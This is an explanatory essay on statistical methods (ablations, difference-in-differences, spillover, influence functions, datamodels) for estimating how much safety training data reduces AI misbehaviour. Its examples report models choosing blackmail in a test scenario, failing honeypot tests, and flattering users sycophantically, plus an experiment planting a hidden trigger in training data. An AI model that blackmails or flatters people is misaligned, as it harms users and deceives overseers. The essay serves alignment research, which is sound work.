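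The researchers trained base models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems that behaved well. They then fine-tuned the models on a small set of ordinary conversations, which taught them to respond as assistants. They fine-tuned the baseline model on the same conversations but did not train it on the documents or stories first. Training on a large collection of documents, with an emphasis on stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories did not focus on blackmail or similar temptations.

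Kutasov and colleagues don't describe any placebo documents, so the treated models had more training than the baseline. Extra text about gardening is unlikely to lower the blackmail rate by 46 points, but we can't tell whether it would lower the rate by 5. The researchers are also unsure which features of the stories matter. Many of the stories showed an AI handling criticism calmly or setting healthy boundaries, but any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might have worked as well. Training a separate model on each type of story, and another on stories without AI, could show which features matter.

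The study also includes a form of dose-response comparison. Models trained on larger collections of documents had lower blackmail rates, and the trend continued up to 350 million tokens. But Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that in one comparison the smaller collections were not random samples of the larger ones, so some of the apparent benefit of more data may have come from better data. They expect this effect to be too small to notice. They could have tested that by training models on random subsets of the largest collection.

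The success of these documents shows that training on text about well-behaved AI can reduce blackmail, but not that science fiction caused it. The filtered arm in Tice and colleagues' study is more direct evidence that ordinary text about AI can encourage misaligned choices, although it comes from much smaller models and a simpler test.

The two studies differ on fiction. Tice and colleagues found that general stories about good AI systems worked much less well than documents about specific high-stakes situations. They suggest that too much of each story is plot and scenery, or that small models cannot apply the lesson to very different situations. Claude may be better at applying it, but the two studies also used different stories, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

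### Following four models through reinforcement learning

A dataset's effect can fade during later training, so Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model and trained each with the same kind of reinforcement learning for harmlessness.

| Version | Constitution documents | Conversations used for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Generic |
| 2 | Yes | The same generic set |
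| 3 | Yes | High-quality conversations about avoiding harm |
| 4 | Yes | High-quality conversations about Claude's values |

The versions that were better aligned at the start stayed better aligned throughout. This makes it less likely that ordinary post-training would erase the documents' effect. But the researchers used only some of Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments, and a full production run might have a different effect.

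Versions 1 and 2 differ only in the documents, so comparing them is a simple ablation. Comparing version 2 with version 3 or 4 shows what better conversations add when the documents are already present. No version used the better conversations without the documents, so the experiment cannot show whether the effects of the two kinds of data overlap.

Kutasov and colleagues also write that the documents and conversations interact positively with reinforcement learning. To establish this, they would need to show that the better versions' lead grew during that training. A constant lead would mean the effects add up, at least when measured in percentage points. The shorter account reports only that the better versions maintained their lead.

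In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the users' requests in the reinforcement learning environments the same but added descriptions of software tools and more varied system prompts. Claude never needed the tools, yet its honeypot results improved slightly faster than with the simple environments alone. Because the researchers added the tool descriptions and new prompts together, we don't know which of them helped.

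### What the experiments can say about released models

These experiments provide good evidence that several kinds of data reduce misalignment in the experimental models, but they do not measure how much any of those datasets contributed to the improvement in released models. According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in the test, but those models also received other changes to their training data, environments and rewards. Kutasov and colleagues say that their findings led to most of the updates to Claude's safety training between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, and that those updates produced a far safer model. It seems likely that the new data helped.

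The remedies probably also overlap, as the dataset and the other changes do in the running example. In the Sonnet 4 experiments, difficult advice and the larger honeypot dataset each reduced misalignment to about 1% on their own, so removing either one from a model trained on both might change almost nothing. Opus 4.5 also received several remedies that each work to some extent on their own, so removing any one of them could have little effect even if all of them are useful.

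To measure that effect, Anthropic would have to start from a checkpoint of Opus 4.5 itself, replace one dataset with placebo data and leave the other remedies in place. It would also need a harder test than the blackmail scenarios, because if both models scored zero, the result would not show whether the dataset was unnecessary or the test had become too easy.

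## Finding a comparison group inside a single run or across versions

A developer that can't afford a second full training run can look for a comparison group inside the existing run. It can compare the model's behaviour on topics the dataset covers with its behaviour on topics the dataset leaves out, or compare the model before and after the dataset was added. These designs are cheap because they mostly reuse existing models. But most of them assume that the dataset has no effect on the comparison group, an assumption that an ablation does not need.

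### Holding out topics at random

Suppose Anthropic had listed 40 kinds of relationship problem, such as jealousy, money and difficult in-laws, and picked 20 at random. It could have written training scenarios for only those 20, trained one model, and tested it on all 40. Both groups of topics would share the same base model, rewards and other safety data, so none of these could explain a difference between them. Random selection should also make the two groups about equally difficult on average.

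In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) used this kind of design to study how much a model retains of a conversation it sees once. They randomly split synthetic conversations into groups of 4,000, trained on some groups and held one back, then checked whether they could use the model's loss to distinguish the trained groups from the held-out one. They could not do so with ordinary conversations, but adding a rare token to each conversation made the training data easier to detect.

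The comparison was part of a larger project to fit ten experiments into one training run. Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, on 210 billion tokens. They replaced 3.7 billion of those tokens, or 1.8%, with experimental material, including facts about invented places, maths problems, answers to benchmark questions, and text that planted a hidden trigger. They did the same with three other models, the largest of which had 2.7 billion weights. Benchmark answers inflated OLMo-2-1B's score by about 1 percentage point when they appeared four times in the training data and by 19 points when they appeared 144 times. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies and reached the same broad conclusions.

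Some of the ten experiments did need a second model. For example, Bordt and Pawelczyk measured how much the maths problems helped by comparing their model with the original OLMo-2-1B, which had the same starting weights and data order but none of the experimental material. One baseline was enough for all the experiments. A developer with many new datasets could save a lot this way, but only if the datasets don't change one another's results.

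### Testing whether experiments interfere

Bordt and Pawelczyk define this condition precisely. Let Yᵢ(S) be the outcome of experiment i in a run that includes the set of experiments S. The experiments are independent if, for every experiment i and every set T of the others,

Yᵢ({i}) has the same distribution as Yᵢ({i} ∪ T)

In other words, an experiment gives the same result whether it runs alone or alongside any other experiments. An interaction between datasets violates this condition. In the running example, the dataset removes 10 points under the old recipe but only 4 under the new one.

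Ten experiments have 1,024 possible combinations, far too many to train. Bordt and Pawelczyk therefore test for dependence with short bursts of extra training:

1. Take a saved checkpoint of the model.
2. Continue training it for 100 steps, with data from one experiment making up about 1% of the total.
3. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments, not just that one.
4. Return to the same checkpoint and repeat this for each experiment, then once more with all the data together.

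The results form a table with one row for each burst of training and one column for each outcome. Large numbers off the diagonal mean that one experiment's data affects another experiment's outcome. Comparing the diagonal with the last row, where the model trains on everything, shows whether each experiment's effect persists when the model also trains on the other experiments' data.

To judge which score changes were large, Bordt and Pawelczyk continued training for 2,000 steps without any experimental data and recorded how much the scores varied. They first tried the method on benchmarks they expected to depend on one another. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. They found no significant dependence among their own experiments, and checkpoints with 7 and 13 billion weights gave the same result.

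The test didn't work for one of the ten experiments, which required certain texts to be absent throughout training. The checkpoint had already been trained on those texts, and 100 steps without them could not undo that. The researchers also warn that experiments on similar behaviours may depend on each other. This is a serious restriction for safety training, where a developer may have separate datasets to discourage flattery, false claims of success and giving in to pressure. These datasets are probably more like the two ARC benchmarks than like invented places and maths problems.

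Such a developer could still use the dependence test by training the model on relationship scenarios for 100 steps, then measuring whether its responses to business plans, essays and broken code have changed. Any change would suggest that those topics are unsuitable as a comparison group. Finding no change would be less informative, because an effect might take more than 100 steps to build up.

### Why a disposition is harder to isolate than a fact

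Facts held out of training make a good comparison group, because learning who governed one invented Martian colony teaches a model nothing about the next. Held-out topics are a weaker comparison group for frankness, because a model that learns to question a one-sided story about a jealous partner may also question one about a difficult mother-in-law, even if the dataset never mentions in-laws. This effect of training data on topics or behaviours that the data does not cover is called *spillover*.

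In the following invented example, the dataset reduces sycophancy by 6 points on the included topics and by 4 points on the held-out ones.

| Topics | Without the dataset (never observed) | With the dataset | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included | 16% | 10% | 6 points |
| Held out | 16% | 12% | 4 points |
| Difference | 0 points | 2 points | 2 points |

The developer has only the model trained with the dataset, so it sees 10% and 12% and measures an effect of 2 percentage points. If the model had applied the lesson equally to every topic, the measured effect would have been zero. The design therefore makes a dataset look less effective the better its lesson generalises, even though developers usually want the lesson to generalise.

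Economists and medical researchers face the same problem when a treatment reaches people in the control group. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) derives what the difference between treated and untreated groups measures in that case:

difference = direct effect + spillover onto the treated − spillover onto the untreated

If both groups receive the same spillover, it cancels and leaves the direct effect. In the example, that would be 2 + 4 − 4 = 2 points. The 2 points correctly measure how much it helps to cover a topic when the dataset already covers many similar ones, but they are a poor measure of the whole dataset's effect.

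*Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers* (Butts, 2021) makes a similar distinction for public policy. A local policymaker may want to know what would happen if their own area joined a programme while every other area stayed as it was, whereas a national policymaker wants to compare the whole programme with no programme. Someone deciding whether to write scenarios about one more topic faces the local policymaker's question. A developer deciding whether to keep the dataset faces the national one, and should care about the average reduction across all 40 topics, which is 5 points.

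The contrast between topics can also be too noisy to use. If the topics' sycophancy rates had a standard deviation of 5 points (an invented figure), comparing 20 topics with 20 others would give a margin of error of about ±3 points, which is larger than the 2-point difference. Testing more conversations per topic would not help much, because the topics themselves differ.

One remedy for spillover is to choose more distant comparison topics. Butts assumes that a policy's effects stop at some distance and uses only areas beyond that distance as controls. He describes two studies of Empowerment Zones, a US programme that gave businesses incentives to locate in poor neighbourhoods. One compared the zones with areas whose applications had been rejected, which were mostly far away, and found significant reductions in poverty. The other used areas within 1,000 feet of a zone and found no significant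 effect. Both findings could be right if the nearby areas also benefited.

For relationship guidance, the nearby areas might be friendships and family quarrels, and the distant ones tax questions and software. But a change in disposition may affect every topic, and Butts's method fails when effects reach everywhere. A model that has become franker in general has no unaffected topics left to use as a comparison. The model's initial rate of sycophancy also differs between distant topics and relationships, so the developer has to compare the changes in the two rates rather than the rates themselves.

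### Difference-in-differences

A *difference-in-differences* design subtracts the change in an untreated group from the change in a treated group over the same period. The two groups can start at different levels, because the design compares only their changes.

Lesci and colleagues used this design to measure memorisation, or how much training on a text improves the model's ability to predict it. For a group of texts that the model trained on at a certain step, the estimate at a later checkpoint is

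effect = (later score − earlier score, trained texts) − (later score − earlier score, held-out texts)

The earlier score comes from just before the model trained on the texts. Two assumptions connect this calculation to the missing counterfactual:

- **Parallel trends.** Without training on them, the model's average score on the trained texts would have changed by the same amount as its score on the held-out texts.
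- **No anticipation.** Training on a text has no effect before it happens.

Both assumptions are easy to accept here. Developers normally shuffle a language model's training data, so the texts in one batch are much like those in any other. If the groups were perfectly random, Lesci and colleagues could have subtracted one group's later score from the other's. Difference-in-differences also works when the groups differ, for example because the held-out texts are harder, provided the model improves on both at the same pace.

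Lesci and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, whose developers published the training data and many intermediate checkpoints. Without training any models themselves, they scored about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out sequences at 96 checkpoints. Larger models memorised more and forgot less, while the smallest kept no lasting trace. Texts from late in training left the strongest traces at the final checkpoint studied. The memorisation pattern in the 410-million-parameter model also predicted the pattern in the 12-billion-parameter model well.

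Training on a batch of texts may improve the model's predictions of all text. The method subtracts this general improvement, because it also appears in the held-out scores, and leaves the model's extra familiarity with those particular texts. This is partly why the method suits studies of memorisation, which are meant to measure that familiarity. In a study of sycophancy, the general improvement could be most of the benefit, and the method would subtract it.

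Researchers can sometimes find comparable groups at a cut-off. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) studies how the choice of tokens in a model's vocabulary affects the model. The algorithm that builds the vocabulary adds candidates in a fixed order and stops at a set size, so the last candidates added should be similar to the first ones left out. A developer that scores possible training scenarios and keeps those above a threshold could compare the model's behaviour on scenarios just above and just below it. The estimate would apply only to scenarios near the threshold, and spillover between them would probably be strong because they are so similar.

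### Applying it to two model versions

A developer can use the same calculation on released models, with the old version as "before", the new version as "after", and guidance on other subjects as the untreated group. Suppose that sycophancy on relationships falls from 24% to 12%, as the behaviour does in the running example, and that in other domains it falls from 10% to 6% (also invented). Then

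(12% − 24%) − (6% − 10%) = −12 + 4 = −8 points

The estimate attributes 8 of the 12 points to the dataset. It assumes that the other changes in the new version would have lowered the rate on relationships to 20%, the same 4-point drop as elsewhere.

But the fall in other domains can also be expressed as a ratio, a drop of 40%. If everything else had removed 40% of the sycophantic answers about relationships, the rate without the dataset would have been 24% × 0.6 = 14.4%. On this ratio scale, the dataset lowered the rate by only 2.4 points. The estimate on the other scale is more than three times as large, although both use the same four numbers. In the running example, the true counterfactual rate is 16% and the true effect is 4 points, so the ratio estimate is too low and the other is too high.

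A known weakness of difference-in-differences is that its parallel-trends assumption can hold on one scale and fail on another. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains that trends that are parallel in the original units will generally not be parallel in logarithms, which turn ratios into differences, and gives the example of choosing between insurance rates and their logarithm. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) show in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* that the assumption holds on every scale essentially only when treatment is as good as random, when outcomes would have stayed stable without it, or when the population is a mixture of those two cases.

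Anthropic did not choose the topic of relationships at random, and the sycophancy rate there was above average, so it had more room to fall. Sycophancy would probably have changed even without the dataset, because so much else changes between versions. The developer therefore has to justify measuring the change on a particular scale.

A ratio seems the better starting point for most of the changes discussed so far. If a more capable model detects missing information in two out of five conversations where its predecessor did not, it will correct more answers in a domain that had more bad ones. An additive scale can also produce impossible results, such as a 4-point fall in a domain that began at 3%. But some changes might be more even across domains, such as when a system prompt removes a stock phrase of praise from about the same share of conversations in each one.

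Older versions can help show whether to compare changes as ratios or in percentage points. Suppose that between the two previous models, neither trained on the dataset, sycophancy had fallen from 30% to 24% on relationships and from 12.5% to 10% elsewhere (invented rates). Both rates fell by a fifth, but the first fell by 6 points and the second by 2.5, which would favour the ratio scale. The developer only has to run its current test on models it already has. The check is partial because the next set of changes may not act in the same way as the last.

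The no-anticipation assumption also needs more care with versions than with Pythia's checkpoints. If the old model had already been trained on an early form of the relationship data, the "before" rate would include some of that data's effect, and the comparison would measure only what the later data added.

A lucky random seed might make the new model less sycophantic in every domain. Difference-in-differences, unlike a plain version comparison, largely cancels that effect if the changes are measured on a suitable scale, but it does not cancel luck that affects only relationships. A developer can roughly estimate the size of that remaining luck by repeating the calculation for each of the other eight guidance domains as if it had been the treated one. If the domains were interchangeable, relationships would show the largest relative improvement of the nine by chance 1 time in 9, so that result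 would be suggestive but weak evidence.

*Loop Before You Leap* (2026) uses the method in an experiment where the researchers trained all the models themselves. They measured how much a model's grammar score changed when they replaced text-only training with a mix of text and images, then compared that change between a standard architecture and one that reuses its layers. Adding images also changed the training text. If the new text affected both architectures equally, its effect would cancel out, but any difference in its effect would remain in the estimate. A new base model may likewise affect two guidance domains differently.

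### When the dataset also improves the other domains

The calculation so far assumes that the relationship data had no effect on other domains. Suppose instead that the rate in those domains would have fallen only from 10% to 8% without the data, and that spillover from the data lowered it further to 6%. The developer would observe the same four rates, but the correct background change would be 2 points (a fifth) instead of 4 points (two-fifths).

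| Why the other domains improved (invented) | Effect on relationships, additive scale | Effect on relationships, ratio scale |
|---|---|---|
| Other changes only | 8 points | 2.4 points |
| Half other changes, half spillover | 10 points | 7.2 points |
| Spillover only | 12 points | 12 points |

Helpful spillover makes both original estimates too small, because the calculation subtracts part of the dataset's benefit. Butts shows that this bias always has the opposite sign to the spillover onto the control group. If relationship training had made the model more sycophantic elsewhere, the estimates would be too large.

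Anthropic found an improvement across all its guidance domains. Either the relationship data made Claude franker in general, or other changes reduced sycophancy everywhere. The other domains are a valid comparison group only if the second explanation is right, because under the first the relationship data affected them too.

A difference-in-differences estimate can't distinguish between the readings, because it assumes one of them. If sycophancy fell by the same proportion in every domain, the ratio estimate would be zero whether the dataset did nothing or its effect transferred fully to the other domains. A larger proportional fall on relationships would be better evidence that the dataset had some effect, but it wouldn't show how much spillover there was. A figure for guidance overall would also need adjusting before being used as a comparison, because it includes the relationship conversations.

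Both readings have some support. The data trained Claude to handle criticism and floods of one-sided detail, which people use in every kind of conversation. In the matched experiments by Tice and Kutasov and their colleagues, training on some situations also improved behaviour in others. In an example from Anthropic that isn't about relationships, a user wanted praise for their writing and then an estimate of their intelligence. Sonnet 4.6 flattered the user, while Mythos Preview explained that it didn't have enough information to judge. Transfer from the relationship data could explain the difference, but a more capable model might also better understand what a writing sample can show.

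It seems most likely that the training on withstanding pressure and the other changes between versions both contributed. There were many other changes, and it would be surprising if none of them affected sycophancy. It would be almost as surprising if the training didn't work when the subject was money.

Anthropic could learn more by comparing how much Claude improved in different domains. If the relationship data was responsible, parenting should have improved more than personal finance, because parenting conversations also tend to involve an absent person whose side Claude hasn't heard. If the model improved generally, there is less reason to expect that order. The comparison would be informative only if Anthropic wrote down its predicted ranking of the domains before looking at the results.

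The analysis could also split each domain by whether the user pushed back. The training scenarios centred on pushback, so the dataset should have helped more in those conversations. A third difference would compare the extra improvement under pushback in relationship conversations with the extra improvement in other domains. This removes changes that affect pushback equally in every domain. But *Three's a crowd* (2026) shows that a third difference doesn't remove spillover bias by itself. The design still needs a comparison group that the treatment did not reach, and withstanding pushback is the learned skill most likely to spread to other domains.

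### Following the behaviour through training

Instead of comparing domains, a developer can follow one behaviour over time. An *interrupted time series* tests many checkpoints from the same run and looks for a break at the step where the dataset enters. A simple version fits the equation

rate at step t = a + b·t + c·D + d·D·(t − t₀) + noise

Here t₀ is the step when the dataset enters, and D is 0 before that step and 1 after it. b is the existing trend, c is the sudden jump, and d is the change in trend. If c and d are both close to zero, the rate continued on its existing trend.

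Comparing checkpoints from before and after a dataset enters a single run removes the confounders that affect version comparisons, because every checkpoint has the same base model and history. It also allows for spillover, since the model is compared with its own past. However, post-training often introduces several datasets together, and a break in behaviour at that point could come from any of them. If the dataset is spread evenly through the whole run, there is no break to find.

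Checkpoints are also noisy. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports that typical differences of a few points on a grammar test were smaller than the variation between checkpoints of a single run. The study therefore averages over the second half of training, but changing that window still flipped the direction of the difference in five or six of 12 pairs of models. A developer who tested one checkpoint just before the data and one just after could easily mistake such a fluctuation for an effect of the data.

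A stronger version would switch the dataset on and off at randomly chosen points. Other changes would be unlikely to follow the same schedule, and each switch would give another comparison. This works best if the effect fades quickly. When Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted single batches of text, the model's loss on a batch was lowest about 25 steps after training on it and then climbed back towards the level of a model that had never seen it. A disposition such as frankness may last much longer. If it persists into the "off" periods, they no longer show how the model behaves without the dataset, and the design understates the effect.

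### Building a comparison from several domains

If no single domain behaves like the relationships domain, a weighted mix of others might. The *synthetic control* method chooses weights so that the mix reproduces the treated group's past, then uses the mix to predict what would have happened without the treatment. A developer could fit the weights on several old versions of the model and apply them to the new one.

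Synthetic control often predicts better than difference-in-differences, according to *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019), but spillover can distort its estimates more. The method gives the most weight to the groups that track the treated group most closely, and the treatment may also reach those groups. If the treated group is relationships, they might be parenting and personal development, where lessons about one-sided stories are most likely to carry over.

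In Anthropic's figures for everyday conversations, relationships had a sycophancy rate of 25%, and only spirituality, at 38%, was higher. The usual method requires non-negative weights that add up to 1, so no mix of other domains could reach 25% without spirituality. If the remaining domains in the mix averaged 9%, spirituality would need a weight of about 55%, and the estimate would depend heavily on how one rather unusual domain changed. The method also works best with a long history before the treatment, but a developer may have only a few earlier models that it can test in the same way.

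### Comparing many models at once

A regression across many models trained on different data replaces the missing counterfactual with a statistical prediction. It estimates how the models' behaviour varies with their training data, adjusting for other characteristics such as size.

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, compared 92 open pretrained models with between 11 million and 110 billion weights. They recorded each model's architecture and the composition of its training data, then fitted decision-tree models to predict scores on 12 benchmarks. Many developers had published only part of this information. To fill the gaps, Liu and colleagues had each model generate 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt and classified the results. The share of web-like text a model produced correlated closely with the share of web text in its known training data.

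Adding these details to model size and number of training tokens reduced prediction error by 3% to 28%, depending on the benchmark. Models with more code in their training data did better at programming, but those with more than roughly 20% to 25% code did worse on several language tasks. A code share of 15% to 25% seemed a reasonable compromise. Models that generated more web-like text tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

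Liu and colleagues then trained small models with 460 million weights on different mixes of data to check two of these findings. The results mostly agreed with the regression, but a model trained on 50% web data did slightly better on one measure of truthfulness than one trained on 30%. The researchers caution that without such experiments, their analysis is observational and can't support causal claims. Developers choose which models to release, and fashions in data and architecture change together over time. A developer that adds more code may also clean its data more carefully.

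The same problem would affect a regression on sycophancy, because companies tend to combine such data with other remedies, and the regression would attribute some of their effect to the data. Few companies publish enough about their post-training for an outsider to adjust for this. Liu and colleagues left out post-trained models, so their results don't cover the stage where most such data enters.

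A cross-model regression may be more useful for estimating the background change. Suppose a developer found a group of models trained without any data against sycophancy, and their sycophancy rates fell steadily as capability rose. The developer could then estimate how much of its own model's improvement to expect from capability alone, and use that estimate as an independent check on the fall it had attributed to "everything else" in a difference-in-differences calculation.

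## Estimating the missing model without retraining it

Every design so far compares the released model with something else, such as a matched model, an unaffected topic or an earlier checkpoint. *Data attribution* methods instead estimate how a trained model would differ if some of its training data had been absent. The developer still measures the released model's behaviour, Y(1), but estimates Y(0) without training the counterfactual model.

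Ilyas and Engstrom give every training example an importance, which is 1 if the example counts normally and 0 if it is absent. Training with these importances produces a model, and testing the model produces a score, so the score is a function f of the importances. Every importance is 1 for the released model, and the counterfactual model differs only in that the target dataset's examples have importance 0. Computing f exactly for the counterfactual model would require retraining, so attribution methods replace f with a formula that is quicker to evaluate.

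### Deriving the influence function

An *influence function* gives the rate at which a model's score changes when one training example counts slightly more or less. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states it for any score that changes smoothly with the model's weights.

Suppose training finds the weights θ with the lowest average loss over N examples. If one example, z, counts more by a small amount ε, training will instead minimise

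average loss(θ) + ε × loss(z, θ)

The slope of a smooth function is zero at its lowest point, so the new best weights θ(ε) satisfy

∇average loss(θ(ε)) + ε × ∇loss(z, θ(ε)) = 0

where ∇, the gradient, lists the slope with respect to each weight. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

H × dθ/dε + ∇loss(z, θ) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇loss(z, θ)

H is the *Hessian*, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Because the formula uses its inverse, H⁻¹, the weights move a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat and only a little where it curves steeply.

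The last step converts the movement of the weights into a change in the score f:

df/dε = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇loss(z, θ)

Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the predicted change in the score is −1/N times this rate. To predict the effect of removing a whole dataset, the developer adds the predictions for its examples.

A model with a single weight shows how good the approximation is. Let the weight be the average of 100 numbers, which is the value that minimises the squared error. If the developer removes k numbers whose own average is m, the weight changes by

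- k(θ − m) / 100 according to the influence function
- k(θ − m) / (100 − k) in reality

When the developer removes one number, the estimate is 99% of the true change. It falls to 80% when they remove 20 numbers and 50% when they remove 50. The influence function is a linear approximation around the full dataset, and the true effect departs further from it as the developer removes more data.

### Where the assumptions fail

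The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that H has an inverse. According to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), neither assumption is safe for modern neural networks. H may have no inverse, in which case the weights' response is not uniquely determined. Developers also usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, to save money and avoid overfitting.

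Researchers commonly use damping, which adds a small constant to H so that it can be inverted. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) shows that for a model that has not fully converged, the damped formula approximates the effect of reducing one example's contribution to the finished model, while penalising large departures from its current weights and predictions. This is a small edit to the released model rather than a retraining without the example, which could have developed the model differently from the start.

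Influence estimates can also fail for whole datasets. Suppose that half of Anthropic's relationship data would have reduced sycophancy as much as all of it did. Making the dataset count slightly less would then change nothing, so its influence would be close to zero, even if removing all of it would raise the sycophancy rate by 4 points. Adding up separate predictions for the dataset and the other changes also leaves out interactions between them. In the running example, the sum would be only half of the 12-point rise from removing them all together.

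A behaviour rate comes from counting answers, so it can't be used in the formula, which requires a differentiable score. Researchers therefore substitute one, such as the probability that the model assigns to a particular frank answer. That probability can rise without any change in how often the model is frank when it writes its own answers.

Reinforcement learning breaks the assumption that the training data is fixed, because the answers a model learns from would change along with the model. An influence function that uses the recorded answers leaves out this part of the effect. Including it would be difficult because a model's choice of words does not change smoothly with its weights. A tiny change in the weights can produce a different word, and everything after it may differ too. The estimate would at least be well defined if Anthropic collected all the graded answers before training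 on them, but the company's post does not specify whether it did.

### Following the actual training run backwards

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, computes the exact slope of f without the Hessian, whether or not training reached a minimum. It goes back through the real training run one step at a time and adds up how much each example's importance at each step affected the final score.

MAGIC still extends a straight line from that slope, so it becomes less accurate as the developer removes more data. It also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's importance must not change the slope erratically. Many standard training procedures do not meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training beforehand often fixed the problem, but MAGIC then cannot measure the effect of the data used in those steps.

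Each backward pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model and gives the slope for one score. Ilyas and Engstrom ran a separate pass for every test question. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that one pass can also give the slope for any weighted sum of scores, so a developer interested in average frankness over 2,000 conversations would need only one pass.

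For a single dataset, even one MAGIC pass takes more compute than an ablation with one run per arm, because the developer already has the released model and only has to train the one without the dataset. But the same pass covers every example, and therefore every dataset. A developer with twenty new datasets could estimate all their effects with the compute of three to five training runs instead of twenty.

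### Datamodels

A *datamodel* is a formula, usually a linear one, that predicts a model's score from the list of data it trained on. In the original approach, researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record each model's score, and fit a regression:

predicted score = b₀ + b₁w₁ + b₂w₂ + … + bₙwₙ

Here wᵢ is 1 if a subset includes example i and 0 if not, and bᵢ is the estimated effect of including that example. Estimating effects for individual examples can require training thousands of models, which rules the method out for anything large.

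Retraining on different subsets becomes more practical when the units are whole datasets. Suppose a developer has twenty datasets and repeats post-training 40 times from one base model, including a different half of the datasets each time, so that each dataset is present in 20 runs and absent from 20. If runs vary by 2 points (the rough figure given earlier for repeating only the safety training) and the effects add up, a well-balanced design would measure each effect to within about ±1.3 points. Ablating each dataset separately with five runs per arm would take 105 runs, even if every comparison shared the same five models trained on all the datasets, and would have a margin of about ±2.7 points.

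However, the regression estimates the dataset's average effect when about half the other data is missing, rather than its effect in the released model. In the running example, if the other changes are present half the time, that average is 7 points, whereas removing the dataset from the released model causes a drop of 4. Leaving out only two or three datasets per run would bring the estimate closer to 4 but would take more runs.

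### How well the predictions match retraining

Researchers usually check attribution methods with the *linear datamodeling score*:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training data to remove, for example 1% each time.
2. Use the attribution method to predict the score after each removal.
3. Retrain the model without each subset and measure the actual score.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between predictions and results, which is 1 if they come in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

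In MAGIC's published checks, the scores are very high for small removals.

| Model | Share removed | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (Ilyas and Engstrom) | 1% | Loss on test images | 0.96 |
| Image classifier, 10 million weights (Chen and colleagues) | 1% | Loss on test images | 0.91 |
| The same classifier | 5% | Loss on test images | 0.78 |
| Language model, 92 million weights (Chen and colleagues) | 1% or 5% | Loss on the next token | Above 0.99 |
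| Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights (Ilyas and Engstrom) | 1% | Loss on exam questions | 0.97 |

Older methods did far worse in Ilyas and Engstrom's tests. The best of them reached about 0.25 on the image classifier and did no better than random guessing on Gemma-2B. Chen and colleagues retrained 300 models for each check. They also looked for ways to reduce the computation MAGIC needs when there are many test questions. With 50 backward passes for 500 questions, their best approximation scored 0.39 on the language model.

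These results are impressive, but they come from a different setting than the relationship data. Both language models were already pretrained, and the checks covered only fine-tuning. For Gemma-2B, fine-tuning changed only a small set of added weights. The outcome measured was always loss.

How the check removes data also matters. If relationship scenarios make up 1% of the training data, removing a random 1% of all examples leaves about 99% of the scenarios in place. Predicting the results of many such removals therefore doesn't show that a method can predict the result of removing an entire dataset, where overlap and saturation have the most effect.

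A rank correlation also ignores the size of the predictions, which matters to anyone who wants to say that a dataset contributed a third of an improvement. A method that predicted effects of 40, 20 and 10 points where the true effects were 4, 2 and 1 would get a perfect score. Ilyas and Engstrom also plotted MAGIC's predictions against the real losses and found that the sizes matched. The predictions of the two older methods were off by at least a factor of ten, and Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit on the same plot.

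### From loss to behaviour

Luo and colleagues tested influence functions on abstention, a behaviour closer to sycophancy, which they defined as the tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion weights. Their smooth score was the average log-probability of suitable replies to 300 such questions. They ranked the training examples by predicted influence, took sets from the top and bottom equal to 2.5% of the data, and retrained from the same base model with the examples in the same order.

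Deleting the selected examples, or counting them twice, had weak and inconsistent effects. Abstention sometimes moved in the opposite direction from the prediction, and changing the strength of the intervention did not produce a steady trend. Results were similar for refusals of harmful requests in the largest model. On one benchmark, deleting the examples that were supposed to encourage refusal lowered the model's safety score from 0.792 to 0.784, and so did deleting the examples that were supposed to discourage refusal.

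Luo and colleagues had much more success when they kept the selected prompts but rewrote the answers. On the same benchmark, they rewrote the examples that supposedly encouraged refusal. The score rose to 0.880 when the new answers were refusals and fell to 0.334 when they complied. Rewriting random examples as refusals barely helped (0.795), but rewriting random examples to comply lowered the score almost as much (0.346). On abstention, rewriting the influential examples worked substantially better in both directions than rewriting random ones. The influence scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, even though they did not reliably predict the effect of deletion.

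However, rewriting a dataset can't replace deleting it in a causal claim. If Anthropic replaced its frank relationship answers with flattering ones and the model became much more sycophantic, that would show the effect of the flattering answers. A model trained on neither dataset might be only slightly more sycophantic than the released one.

Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, report similar trouble with broad habits that OLMo models pick up in supervised fine-tuning. They tried many attribution methods, filtered out the data associated with each habit, and retrained. Filtering often had very little effect, including on the habit of telling users "your feelings are valid", which is close to sycophancy in relationship guidance. A warm tone may run through so much of the data that no small subset is responsible for it. The filtered examples could then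 have contributed to the habit without being necessary for it.

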